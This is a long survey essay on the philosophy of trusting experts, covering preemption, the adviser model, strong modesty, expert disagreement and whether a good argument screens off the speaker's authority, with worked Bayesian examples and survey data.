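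Huang's *Track Records* uses a simulation to show that even complete and public records can mislead. The simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values from 0 to 1. In each round, all of them toss the coin once and update their credences, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. They then combine their updated credences with the average opinion of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses so far. This group ranges from the top 5 per cent for the most selective scientists to the top half for the least selective.

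Huang ran the simulation 600 times, for 100 rounds each. On average, the scientists were less accurate than in a version where each relied only on her own tosses. Being highly trusted was also a much less reliable sign of accuracy. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records by luck, and their errors spread because so many colleagues consulted them. After that, opinions were so alike that it was hard to tell from the scientists' records who was more accurate. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, someone who estimates 70 per cent will predict its tosses barely better than someone who estimates 72 per cent.

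Accuracy rose greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round before consulting one another, but only modestly when half of them chose at random whom to consult. Waiting is hard because real evidence can be slow and expensive to collect, and choosing at random is hard because each scientist has good reason to prefer colleagues with better records. Huang also describes a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which people learn only gradually whom to consult and the reliable ones come to lead. So her result is mainly a warning against trusting short records. The warning also applies to novices, because a novice who goes by a scientist's reputation is relying on other scientists to have judged the record well.

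### Trusting the right people already

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem. He agrees that people use Goldman's five kinds of evidence and that this evidence can help, but thinks they mostly use it to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust a professor at one of them, while someone who distrusts them will look for credentials elsewhere and may apply the same tests just as carefully.

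*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), by Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, suggests that people also judge credentials by the conclusions that come with them. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 American adults and used a questionnaire to classify their values as more individualistic and hierarchical or more egalitarian and communal. Participants read about a fictional scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. His credentials were always the same, but a randomly assigned excerpt from his book presented climate change either as an established danger or as unsettled. Participants then said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert on climate change.

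When a scientist called global warming a danger, individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to consider him an expert. When he called the question unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to consider him one. The groups were similarly divided over nuclear waste and concealed-handgun laws.

These participants may have been rational. Someone with good reason to be confident about the climate can treat a scientist's contrary conclusion as a sign that the scientist is unreliable, just as Ann trusts Beth less because of Beth's views on related moral questions. But they would then be relying on their own opinion about the disputed question. Independence rules this out, and a novice isn't supposed to have such an opinion. The experiment therefore supports Levy's view that checking credentials will rarely settle a dispute in which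 people have already taken sides.

It gives less support to his broader pessimism. Not all trust has to rest on trust in someone else. A person who has watched forecasts come true and medicines work has some evidence of her own that the institutions behind them produce knowledge. That evidence is a much stronger reason to trust experts about tomorrow's weather than about the long-term effects of a lockdown.

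Levy would rather change the environment in which people choose whom to trust. He compares this with the growth of large, anonymous societies, where regulations and trade associations developed because buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. He wants similar arrangements to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts easier to notice than charlatans. He admits that this could give governments or companies too much power. Whoever runs such a system would also have to decide which sources are reliable, despite being a novice in most of the fields concerned.

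## Whether an outsider should simply adopt the experts' view

Suppose the wedding planner has good reason to trust a forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 70 per cent. The planner has looked at the sky, thought back over other summers and estimated 40 per cent. She could combine the two figures, giving the forecaster's more weight, or drop her own and adopt 70.

### Preemption

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014) argues that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons for and against believing it, rather than be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The planner needn't forget what she saw in the sky, but she shouldn't use it to decide how likely rain is.

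Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her hurry or the risk of a fine. Raz held that such authority is normally justified when people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by judging each case themselves. Zagzebski argued similarly that a person should accept someone else as an authority on what to believe if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting the other's belief than by working it out herself.

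The analogy with law has limits. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but points out that a government can create a reason to drive on the left simply by ordering it. A forecaster can only pass on the reasons she has for expecting rain, so the planner must have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. It isn't enough that the forecaster is the best source available. Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a student who is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al would make fewer mistakes by copying Sue, but that doesn't justify him in believing what she says.

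### The argument from accuracy

Raz's main argument concerns someone who must repeatedly decide whether to sell shares. She knows only that a financial adviser gets such decisions right more often than she does. Her results will improve if she gives the adviser's opinion extra weight but sometimes sticks to her own, though they will reach the adviser's level only if she defers completely.

Suppose the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and the investor 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the adviser will be right in 27 of those. If the investor sticks to her own view in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if she always defers to the adviser.

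Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. People tend to guess green about 75 per cent of the time, which makes them right in 62.5 per cent of cases. Rats always choose green and are right in 75 per cent.

This is a good reason for the investor always to choose the adviser's answer, but it doesn't make her own opinion worthless. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that she would do just as well if she kept her own reasons and gave the adviser's opinion enough weight to override them every time. Bayes' rule, applied to the figures above, weighs the two opinions this way. She should be 95 per cent sure of the adviser's answer if she had reached it herself, and 79 per cent sure if she hadn't. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90 per cent sure in both cases and would lose useful information.

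Keren adds that an investor has to sell or not sell, whereas a believer can also suspend judgment. If she suspends judgment whenever she and the adviser disagree, her false beliefs will fall from 10 in 100 to 3, but her true beliefs will also fall, from 90 to 63. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too. She says that whether to be more cautious than the authority depends on how much one minds being wrong compared with missing a truth.

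Whether the investor should use her own opinion depends on how independent her errors are of the adviser's. If she has only skimmed figures that he has studied closely, her agreement may count for no more as evidence than that of a guru's blind follower. In that case, she should be 90 per cent sure of his answer whether or not she agrees with it. The dispute about preemption is therefore largely about whether a layperson's opinion still adds information once she knows the expert's.

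### Reasons thrown away

Preemption looks most natural when the layperson and the expert disagree. Christoph Jäger argued in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that it gives odd results when they already agree. Suppose the planner expects rain because her barometer is falling, and the forecaster then predicts rain too. Under preemption, the planner must stop basing her belief on the barometer and rely on the forecaster alone. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, suggests that it is more rational for her to take the agreement as a sign that her own reason was good.

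Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that preemption discards support for a claim. If a layperson's own reason and the expert's opinion are consistent, and neither makes the other less likely, the claim can be more probable given both than given the expert's opinion alone. Defenders of preemption answer that the expert has probably used the layperson's reason already, so the layperson would be counting it twice. Jäger replies that "the barometer is falling" and "an expert expects rain partly because the barometer is falling" are different reasons. But different reasons can carry the same information. If the forecaster had already used the barometer reading when she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, the planner shouldn't raise the figure to 80. If she worked from charts made before the barometer fell, the reading may well add information.

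Experts don't always know what a layperson knows. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should make part of a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, and set off without explaining. Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński's reasons were good and that the instructor hadn't considered them. Bocheński obeyed, and was probably still wise to, since he had no idea what the instructor knew about the route.

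Jäger also objects that preemption does nothing for understanding. Good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong and where it was right, rather than swap their reasons for the teacher's conclusion. Jäger calls someone who helps in this way a Socratic authority, and such a person may not know the answer herself. But a pupil can keep examining her own reasons while letting the teacher's opinion determine how confident she should be.

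### A narrower kind of preemption

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a version of preemption that doesn't rest on Raz's argument. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, explains it with widgets that look red. Once a trustworthy colleague says that the widgets are under red light, their looking red is no longer a reason to think they are red, however often one looks. He argues that a recognised expert's opinion affects a layperson's own reasons in the same way:

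1. If the layperson adds her own evidence to the expert's opinion, her credence will differ at least slightly from the expert's.
2. The expert has very probably considered that evidence already and weighed it better than she can.
3. So a credence that differs from the expert's for this reason is very probably less rational.

The argument covers only evidence that belongs to the expert's field. It also does not apply if the layperson has reason to think that the expert missed some of her evidence, relied on considerations from outside the field, or was addressing a question with several equally rational answers. Because of the last exception, anyone who accepts permissivism about many questions will find fewer cases in which experts preempt.

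Critics of preemption often ask what a patient should do if her doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski says that the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient could reach that conclusion only by using her own beliefs about pills, which preemption does not allow. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. He thinks the patient must instead appeal to something outside the doctor's special competence, such as what other doctors say or a contradiction in the advice.

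He adds that a claim can sound absurd and be true. If a rope pulled tight around the equator is lengthened by 12 metres, it can be raised 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people expect the gap to be close to zero. A layperson who rejected every expert claim that struck her as absurd would reject this one too.

### The predatory expert

Lackey presents a more disturbing problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, describes one of Lackey's cases, an American gynaecologist who used his medical standing to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. When a patient voices concern, the doctor assures her that the procedure is standard practice. Whether it is standard is a medical question, so preemption seems to require her to believe him and disregard her own reasons for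 doubt.

Hexsel, who defends a restricted form of Constantin and Grundmann's view, replies that preemption applies only when someone learns what an expert really believes, and this doctor is lying. If he speaks after the assault has begun, the patient already has good reason to distrust him. If he reassures her beforehand, she can reason that he would say the same thing whether or not he meant to assault her. So his reassurance is no evidence that he is harmless, and she needs no medical knowledge to see this.

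That reasoning is correct, but an honest doctor would give the same reassurance, so the patient still has to judge when to take the worse possibility seriously. Usually she is alerted by her own sense that the examination isn't right. Hexsel could treat that sense as evidence about the doctor's honesty rather than about medicine, which would allow the patient to use it. But the same observation bears on both questions, and a frightened patient can't be expected to work out which use is allowed.

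### The expert as adviser

Lackey proposes instead treating experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to be weighed with everything else one knows. Jurors do this when each side in a trial calls its own expert. An adviser should be reliable, and also able to explain her view and answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague told her in passing, and she hasn't seen the test results. Her statement is true and she has good grounds to believe it, but Lackey thinks it falls short of what a patient may expect from an expert, because she couldn't answer questions about it.

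The adviser model also protects people who trust the wrong authorities. Lackey argues that someone brought up among white supremacists might conscientiously judge that she does best by believing what they teach, and so pass Zagzebski's test. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't genuine authorities, though he admits that this doesn't help people who can't tell. A person who has relied on one authority for years, without collecting evidence of her own, also has very little evidence to use if she stops trusting that authority.

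An obvious objection is that a complete novice has nothing to weigh. Lackey answers that the novice may still have evidence that the expert is reliable, which can make the expert's opinion almost decisive. She also suggests following an expert unless one is certain that the expert is wrong. This seems a poor rule because, as Hexsel notes Grundmann has pointed out, laypeople are often certain of falsehoods, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. The adviser model is more plausible without this rule. The planner should give her own opinion as much weight as its independent information deserves, which is close to none if an honest forecaster has already taken account of everything the planner knows.

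### Strong modesty

Zagzebski's thesis is about one authority at a time. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* defends a more general rule, which he calls strong modesty. He says that in almost all cases a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among her peers and superiors, and that she should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any other peer.

Lewis begins with Adam and Beatrice, peers who have discussed at length whether a certain tree is an oak. Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4. Oliver has never seen the tree, but he knows their credences and that they are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so Lewis thinks he should settle on 0.6. If the same thing happened with 10,000 trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference each time than by leaning towards Adam. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about the two of them, so he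 should settle on 0.6 as well.

Adam may feel that this ignores what he knows about the shape of the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects the leaves, so using them again would count them twice. A defender of equal weight can say the same about Vera. The reply is persuasive if Oliver can treat the two credences as equally good summaries. But it doesn't show that averaging is always the right way to combine credences, and averaging was wrong for the two doctors who agreed about a dosage.

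Lewis thinks one's own opinion should count for almost nothing next to an epistemic superior's. He compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Anyone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more about the time from the sundial, and averaging the two would make the answer worse. His rule of thumb is to find the group best placed to answer a question and believe what they agree on. If they don't agree, one should have little confidence in any answer.

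It can be hard to identify the right experts to follow. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives could become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Most explosives experts would have said no, while physicists on the secret atomic bomb project would have said yes. He also says that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to take up the subject. After allowing for such effects, Lewis puts his own credence in God's existence at about 0.1. Someone else could apply strong modesty just as sincerely, make different allowances and reach a very different figure.

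### When a whole field may be wrong

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty. He thinks incentives can leave whole institutions or fields making mistakes that an outsider can see. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money by trading on it, which tends to remove the error. Many other systems offer no such reward. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believes kept money too tight for years and cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. The bank's governors gained nothing personally from a better policy, and outside critics had no way to profit from correcting the mistake.

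Incentives can also leave a useful question unstudied. When standard light boxes didn't cure his wife's winter depression, Yudkowsky looked for research on much brighter light and found none. He filled their home with bulbs, which apparently worked. One recovery is weak evidence that the treatment works, but trying it was cheap and didn't go against any established expert opinion.

Lewis answers objections of this kind by saying that anyone who wants to dismiss the experts must answer the question "How are you better?" Showing that economists have a poor forecasting record doesn't help someone whose own record is no better. Political bias may affect amateur economists as much as professionals. Even if a bias affects only the experts, they may still be more reliable than the critic. A drug company, for example, wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but it will find them easier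 to get if the drug does work. If one group of experts is hopeless, another group may still know more than the critic.

Lewis is also unimpressed by the record of well-known contrarians. His impression is that the good ones are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not, though he gives no count. If he is right, a good contrarian's dissent should lower one's confidence in the consensus without leading one to adopt the contrarian's view.

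Yudkowsky's story about the Bank of Japan holds up fairly well against Lewis's question, because he didn't rely on a monetary theory of his own. He sided with economists who were already criticising the bank, and used the governors' incentives to explain why the bank might ignore them. Lewis could accept this as a case of choosing the right experts, but then an outsider who practises modesty must still judge how an institution works. An argument from incentives is much weaker when the outsider has nothing else. It can give her a reason to trust a field less, but she can't use it to work out the right answer.

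### What a group loses when everyone defers

Even if deference makes each person more accurate, a group in which everyone deferred would stop learning, because nobody would collect new evidence or find mistakes in accepted views. Lewis admits that this kind of modesty could be parasitic, since modest people depend on others to work things out for themselves.

Deference also makes opinions harder to combine. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam's 0.8, and then tells people only her new figure. Charlie has looked at the tree and independently reached 0.4. If he averages the three figures he knows, he gets 0.6, whereas the average of the three original impressions is 0.53. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, and the error could grow as more people adjust their views and pass them on.

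Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two credences. The first, which he calls the credence "by my lights", is based on a person's own look at the evidence. The second is her credence all things considered, after she has allowed for what everyone else thinks. Beatrice should report 0.4 to people who are collecting opinions, but act on 0.6. A scientist can likewise spend years on a theory that she thinks is probably false, because a community that explores many unlikely theories has a good chance of finding a true one.

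Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who does something similar. He argues for his own view of monetary policy but says that, if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy. Perhaps few people can keep this up. Lewis concedes that original researchers might need to be overconfident to do their best work, in which case other people would have to make the sober overall judgments. Even so, reporting both figures takes little effort and lets anyone who combines opinions see which ones are independent.

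### When the experts are split

Neither preemption nor strong modesty gives much guidance when experts disagree among themselves. If able specialists divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, and an outsider who picks one at random and defers to her has only an even chance of being right. Some philosophers go further and conclude that subjects such as ethics, where the main disputes never seem to end, have no experts.

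Lackey sets out an argument that a field has no experts if equally able people disagree about most of its questions. It assumes that experts must have knowledge, and that someone doesn't know she is right if she has no more reason to think her opponent is mistaken than to think she is. Lackey describes two ways to resist the argument. First, specialists who disagree about whether abortion is wrong still largely agree on which considerations matter, such as the rights of the mother and whether a fetus is a person, so they may be experts on the arguments. Second, one side may be right and reliably give correct answers, whether or not its members count as knowing them.

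The second possibility is of little use to an outsider who can't tell which side it is. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who notes that we have no independent check on who is getting moral questions right. Nothing confirms a moral theory the way an eclipse can confirm an astronomer's calculations. Bernard Williams went further and wrote that there are, "notoriously, no ethical experts". He thought it absurd that a student who hadn't followed a professor's moral reasoning should have any reason to accept the conclusion on the professor's authority. Zagzebski disagrees. She thinks people can take moral beliefs on authority as they do other beliefs, though they can't acquire moral understanding that way.

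Lackey believes that her adviser model solves the problem. American hospitals commonly employ ethics consultants, who help doctors think through the options but rarely tell them what to do. A family can tell whether a consultant listens and explains the choices clearly, even if they can't tell whether her moral views are true. This explains well why consultants are useful, but it doesn't identify anyone whose conclusions the family should believe. A clear and sympathetic consultant may be no more likely to be right than a muddled one. Consultants help mostly by showing the family considerations that they can then judge for themselves.

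Whether lasting division counts against a field also depends on its cause. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, by Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, reports a 2017 survey of 3,367 people. The researchers asked 457 climate scientists, 200 climate policy experts, 697 undergraduates in Dublin and 1,914 graduates of the University at Buffalo about disagreement in climate science. They asked 99 astrophysicists about disagreement in their own field, the physics of cosmic rays. The table gives average ratings for three of the groups, with higher numbers meaning more disagreement, a more important cause or stronger agreement with the statement.

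| | Climate scientists | Graduates, on climate science | Astrophysicists, on cosmic rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the experts disagree (0 to 3) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Cause: political ideology (0 to 4) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Cause: financial incentives (0 to 4) | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Cause: difficulty of getting the right data (0 to 4) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Equally informed experts can reasonably draw different conclusions (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
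| Dissent from equally informed people sometimes makes me less confident (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

The astrophysicists reported the most disagreement, but attributed it to scarce data and hardly at all to politics or money. They were also the most willing to lose confidence when a well-informed colleague disagreed. Graduates blamed politics and money for disputes in climate science much more than climate scientists did. These are all opinions about the causes of disagreement, so scientists may be too generous about their own field, and the graduates' suspicions aren't direct evidence of bias. Beebe and colleagues read those suspicions as a sign that people distrust individual scientists more than their methods.

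How divided a field looks depends partly on which question people have in mind. Among the climate scientists, atmospheric specialists reported more disagreement than ecologists did. Beebe and colleagues suggest that an ecologist may think of whether the planet is warming, on which climate scientists agree, while an atmospheric physicist may think of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, on which their models differ. An outsider who hears that the experts are split should therefore find out which question divides them. She may be able to defer to them on whether the planet is warming and still have to spread her credence over several estimates of how much warming a doubling would cause.

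Cosmic-ray physics shows that a field can be deeply divided and still have experts. The survey didn't include philosophers or ethicists, and the comparison with physicists only partly supports treating them as experts. The physicists mostly lack data, and largely agree about what kind of data they need. Philosophers who disagree about abortion usually know the same facts and arguments, and no observation they could make would settle the dispute. An outsider can still learn from them which positions are consistent and which popular arguments fail. But she has little reason to adopt one philosopher's answer on abortion itself when equally able and informed philosophers reject it.

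## Whether a good argument makes the speaker's standing irrelevant

When an outsider can follow an expert's reasoning, it is less clear why the expert's credentials should still matter. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that they hardly matter to someone who fully knows the arguments.

He compares two situations. In one, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes. Neither gives any reasons. Arthur has a credence of 0.9 in Barry's claim and 0.1 in Charles's. In the other, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith. Each says his argument is the best he can make. Arthur again has a credence of 0.9 in David's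 claim and 0.1 in Ernie's.

Arthur then asks Barry and Charles for their reasons. They give equally good technical cases, and the references check out, so Barry keeps at most a small advantage. Arthur also learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Whatever those credentials are, David's claim is still far more plausible than Ernie's. Yudkowsky concludes that we still want to hear the argument when we know a speaker's authority, but that the authority tells us little more once we fully know the argument. He assumes that Arthur understands the technical material, because otherwise the arguments are "just impressive noises".

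### Screening off

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10 per cent of the night, and when it is running, the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put the chance at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change this. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowing whether the sprinkler is running *screens off* the time of day.

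His causal chain for arguments runs from the truth of a claim to the quality of the arguments for it, and from there to what experts believe. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet good arguments tend to accept them. So an expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist, and therefore that the claim is true. Someone who already knows how good the arguments are learns nothing more from that sign:

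P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The same reasoning favours any evidence closer to the question. In *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky notes that Lord Kelvin was a greater authority on whether the Wright brothers' plane would fly than the brothers themselves, who were bicycle mechanics. His authority would matter much less to someone who could follow the brothers' calculations, and not at all to someone who watched the plane fly.

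Defenders of preemption use "screening off" for the opposite claim. On the view Grundmann defends, an expert's judgment screens off the layperson's own reasons. Each claim can be right about a different person. Someone who can judge the argument perfectly learns nothing more about its conclusion from the expert's opinion. But if a person's impression of the argument adds nothing to what the expert has already considered, the expert's opinion makes that impression irrelevant. Most readers are somewhere between these two cases.

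### A reader who may be wrong

Yudkowsky's equation applies to someone who knows how good an argument is, but a real reader knows only how good it seems to her. Her impression and the expert's belief are both fallible evidence of how good the argument is, and knowing one doesn't make the other redundant.

Suppose a claim is true if a certain argument for it is sound, and false otherwise. The odds are even to begin with. A reader who judges such arguments correctly 70 per cent of the time finds this one sound, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 7/3. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time rejects it, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9. If their errors are independent, the odds become

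1 × 7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27

and the reader's credence should be about 0.21. If her own check were 99 per cent reliable, the odds would be 99 × 1/9 = 11 to 1, and her credence should be about 0.92. The table also shows what happens if the expert agrees with her.

| Reader's reliability | Credence before hearing the expert | If the expert rejects the argument | If the expert accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
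| 70% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

Only a reader who never made mistakes could ignore the expert completely. For the weakest readers, the expert's verdict matters more than the argument, even though they have read the argument and think they understand it.

Assuming independent errors may also give her judgment too much weight. If every argument that misleads the expert would mislead her too, the expert is right whenever they disagree, and her credence should fall to 0. In practice, a layperson's errors probably include many of the expert's, though she might catch a few mistakes that an expert misses.

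### What the argument leaves out

Yudkowsky accepts that a reader can judge an argument correctly and still be misled, because the argument may leave out evidence. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing what a lesser authority considered doesn't make up for what that person didn't know. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He therefore thinks people should trust the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself when both say the same thing about Bayesian probability. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to establish it despite Jaynes's greater authority.

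The speaker's standing can matter a great deal if the speaker chooses which evidence to present. Suppose that twenty independent studies bear on a claim, eight favourable and twelve unfavourable. Each favourable study doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each unfavourable one halves them. An advocate describes the eight favourable studies accurately and doesn't mention the others. A reader who starts at even odds, checks all eight and assumes there are no more will reach odds of 256 to 1, a credence of 0.996. All twenty studies together would give odds of 1 to 16, a credence of about 0.06.

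She judged everything she saw correctly. Information about the speaker, or the opinion of someone who knew the other twelve studies, would have helped her. If she had known that there were twenty studies in total and that the advocate would mention every favourable one, she could have worked out that the rest were unfavourable.

Credentials can also affect what a bad argument shows. Yudkowsky says that if Ernie's poor argument is the best he can give, it hardly matters whether he is a physicist or a clown. This seems wrong if other people might know better arguments. When a leading physicist who has spent years on a claim can offer only a weak case for it, a stronger one probably doesn't exist. A clown's failure to find one is much weaker evidence against the claim.

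Mathematics comes closest to the ideal case, because a mathematical argument can be complete. A single counterexample refutes a general claim. The Jacobian conjecture implied that a certain kind of polynomial map, which turns one list of numbers into another, can always be reversed. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) presents such a map, found with the help of an AI model, and three different inputs that all give the same output, so it can't be reversed. Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". People who can do the calculation don't need to ask how reliable the model is.

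A reader who has a 99 per cent chance of judging each step of a long proof correctly has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred steps without a mistake. That is one reason Kelly's lone mathematician should take notice when her colleagues reject her proof.

### What one person cannot check

Most of what people know is much further from the ideal case. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

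For some beliefs he couldn't do even that. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never follow the case for relativity, however long he tried. He still thinks his belief in it is rational, because he has good reason to think that physicists have good reasons. If that weren't enough to make a belief rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

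Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The researchers then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. One group of forty people spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the analysis. One person would need about 160 years to do this much of the work. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Hardwig adds that many of the authors wouldn't know where a given number in the paper came from. Bugg also expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years, so anyone repeating the work alone would finish long after the result was obsolete.

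Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In his view, a layperson may raise objections, but she must let the experts judge them, even if an objection they reject still seems good to her. This is sound advice about most technical questions, but it is too strong for mistakes that she can check as reliably as the experts can, such as a column of figures that doesn't add up.

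He also claims, more oddly, that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. He argues that the case for a claim is no stronger after the layperson learns that an expert has evidence for it. That is true of the case the expert could present, but the layperson is now better informed. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, accepts that evidence of evidence is not always evidence, but shows that it is if a screening-off condition holds. Yudkowsky's chain has this structure, since an expert's belief makes it more likely that good arguments exist, and good arguments make it more likely that the claim is true. This structure makes the expert's opinion redundant for someone who knows the arguments, but it also makes that opinion evidence for someone who doesn't.

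### Thinking for oneself

Teachers often tell students to study both sides of a public controversy and make up their own minds. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that this is usually a poor way to find the truth. He defines critical thinking as judging the arguments on their merits and giving no extra weight to the fact that an expert accepts them. He compares this with believing what most experts believe and with suspending judgment.

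If the experts agree, Huemer says, a student who thinks the question through gains nothing by reaching the same conclusion. If she disagrees, she is probably wrong, and if she can't decide, she has probably missed a truth she could have learned by asking them. If the experts are divided, they are evidently unreliable on the question and she probably is too, so she would do as well to suspend judgment from the start.

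Huemer tests whether teachers believe their own advice by imagining a professor who has no time to study whether there are moral facts. A sincere undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course tells her that he has studied the question thoroughly and concluded that moral statements don't describe facts at all. She presumably wouldn't adopt his view based on his report. But if his method isn't reliable enough for her to trust his conclusion, it is hard to see why he should trust it.

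This is a good argument against being confident in conclusions one has reached alone, but a weaker one against looking at the evidence, because a student can use both her own judgment and the experts'. Huemer replies that her opinion should count for very little beside those of many experts, and that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, so the small gain from including hers isn't worth the risk of overweighting it. He doesn't estimate how large this tendency is, and the student can reduce the risk by reporting her own impression separately from her final credence, as Lewis recommends.

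Huemer also allows exceptions. People often have to think for themselves about their private lives, because no expert has studied their situation. They may also do better than the experts on a public question if the experts are too biased to weigh the arguments properly, or haven't tried to. Occasional bias among experts isn't enough, since ordinary people are sometimes biased too.

Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies that trusting authorities reasonably already requires critical thinking, so if the trust is responsible, the thinking must be too. He is right that a student has to work out who the experts are and whether they agree. But that is critical thinking about sources, and Huemer objected to critical thinking about the subject itself, which a student could do very badly even if they were good at judging sources.

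In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes discovering that he was hopeless at judging arguments about ancient history. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewritten history of the ancient Near East, it seemed obviously correct. Then so did the rebuttals, the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

Reading other unorthodox writers finally helped Alexander, because they were almost as persuasive but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible on this subject and decided to believe the archaeology professors. This test is useful because a reader who finds four incompatible theories all seemingly proven can tell that she is wrong about at least three, even if she doesn't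 know the right answer.

He gives a Bayesian reason for ignoring such arguments. If false arguments in a field convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and he should keep his previous credence. That is correct, but he also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the speaker was right, which doesn't follow. If he began with a credence of 0.01 in an unorthodox theory, and sound arguments convinced him 95 per cent of the time and unsound ones 80 per cent, being convinced should raise his credence slightly, to about 0.012.

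Alexander limits this policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks many people should use it much more widely, because otherwise any clever politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He admits that a person who rejects whatever sounds strange will also reject true claims that sound strange to her, which in some circles include "astrology doesn't work". He thinks people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

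### When talking about the speaker is a fallacy

Logic textbooks traditionally treat both appeals to authority and attacks on the speaker as fallacies. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) discusses the philosopher Douglas Walton's outline of an appeal to authority, in which an expert asserts that a claim in her field is known to be true, and the conclusion is that the claim is true. Such an argument can be strong evidence, though not proof, since experts make mistakes. Its strength depends on how much more likely the expert would be to assert the claim if it were true than if it were false.

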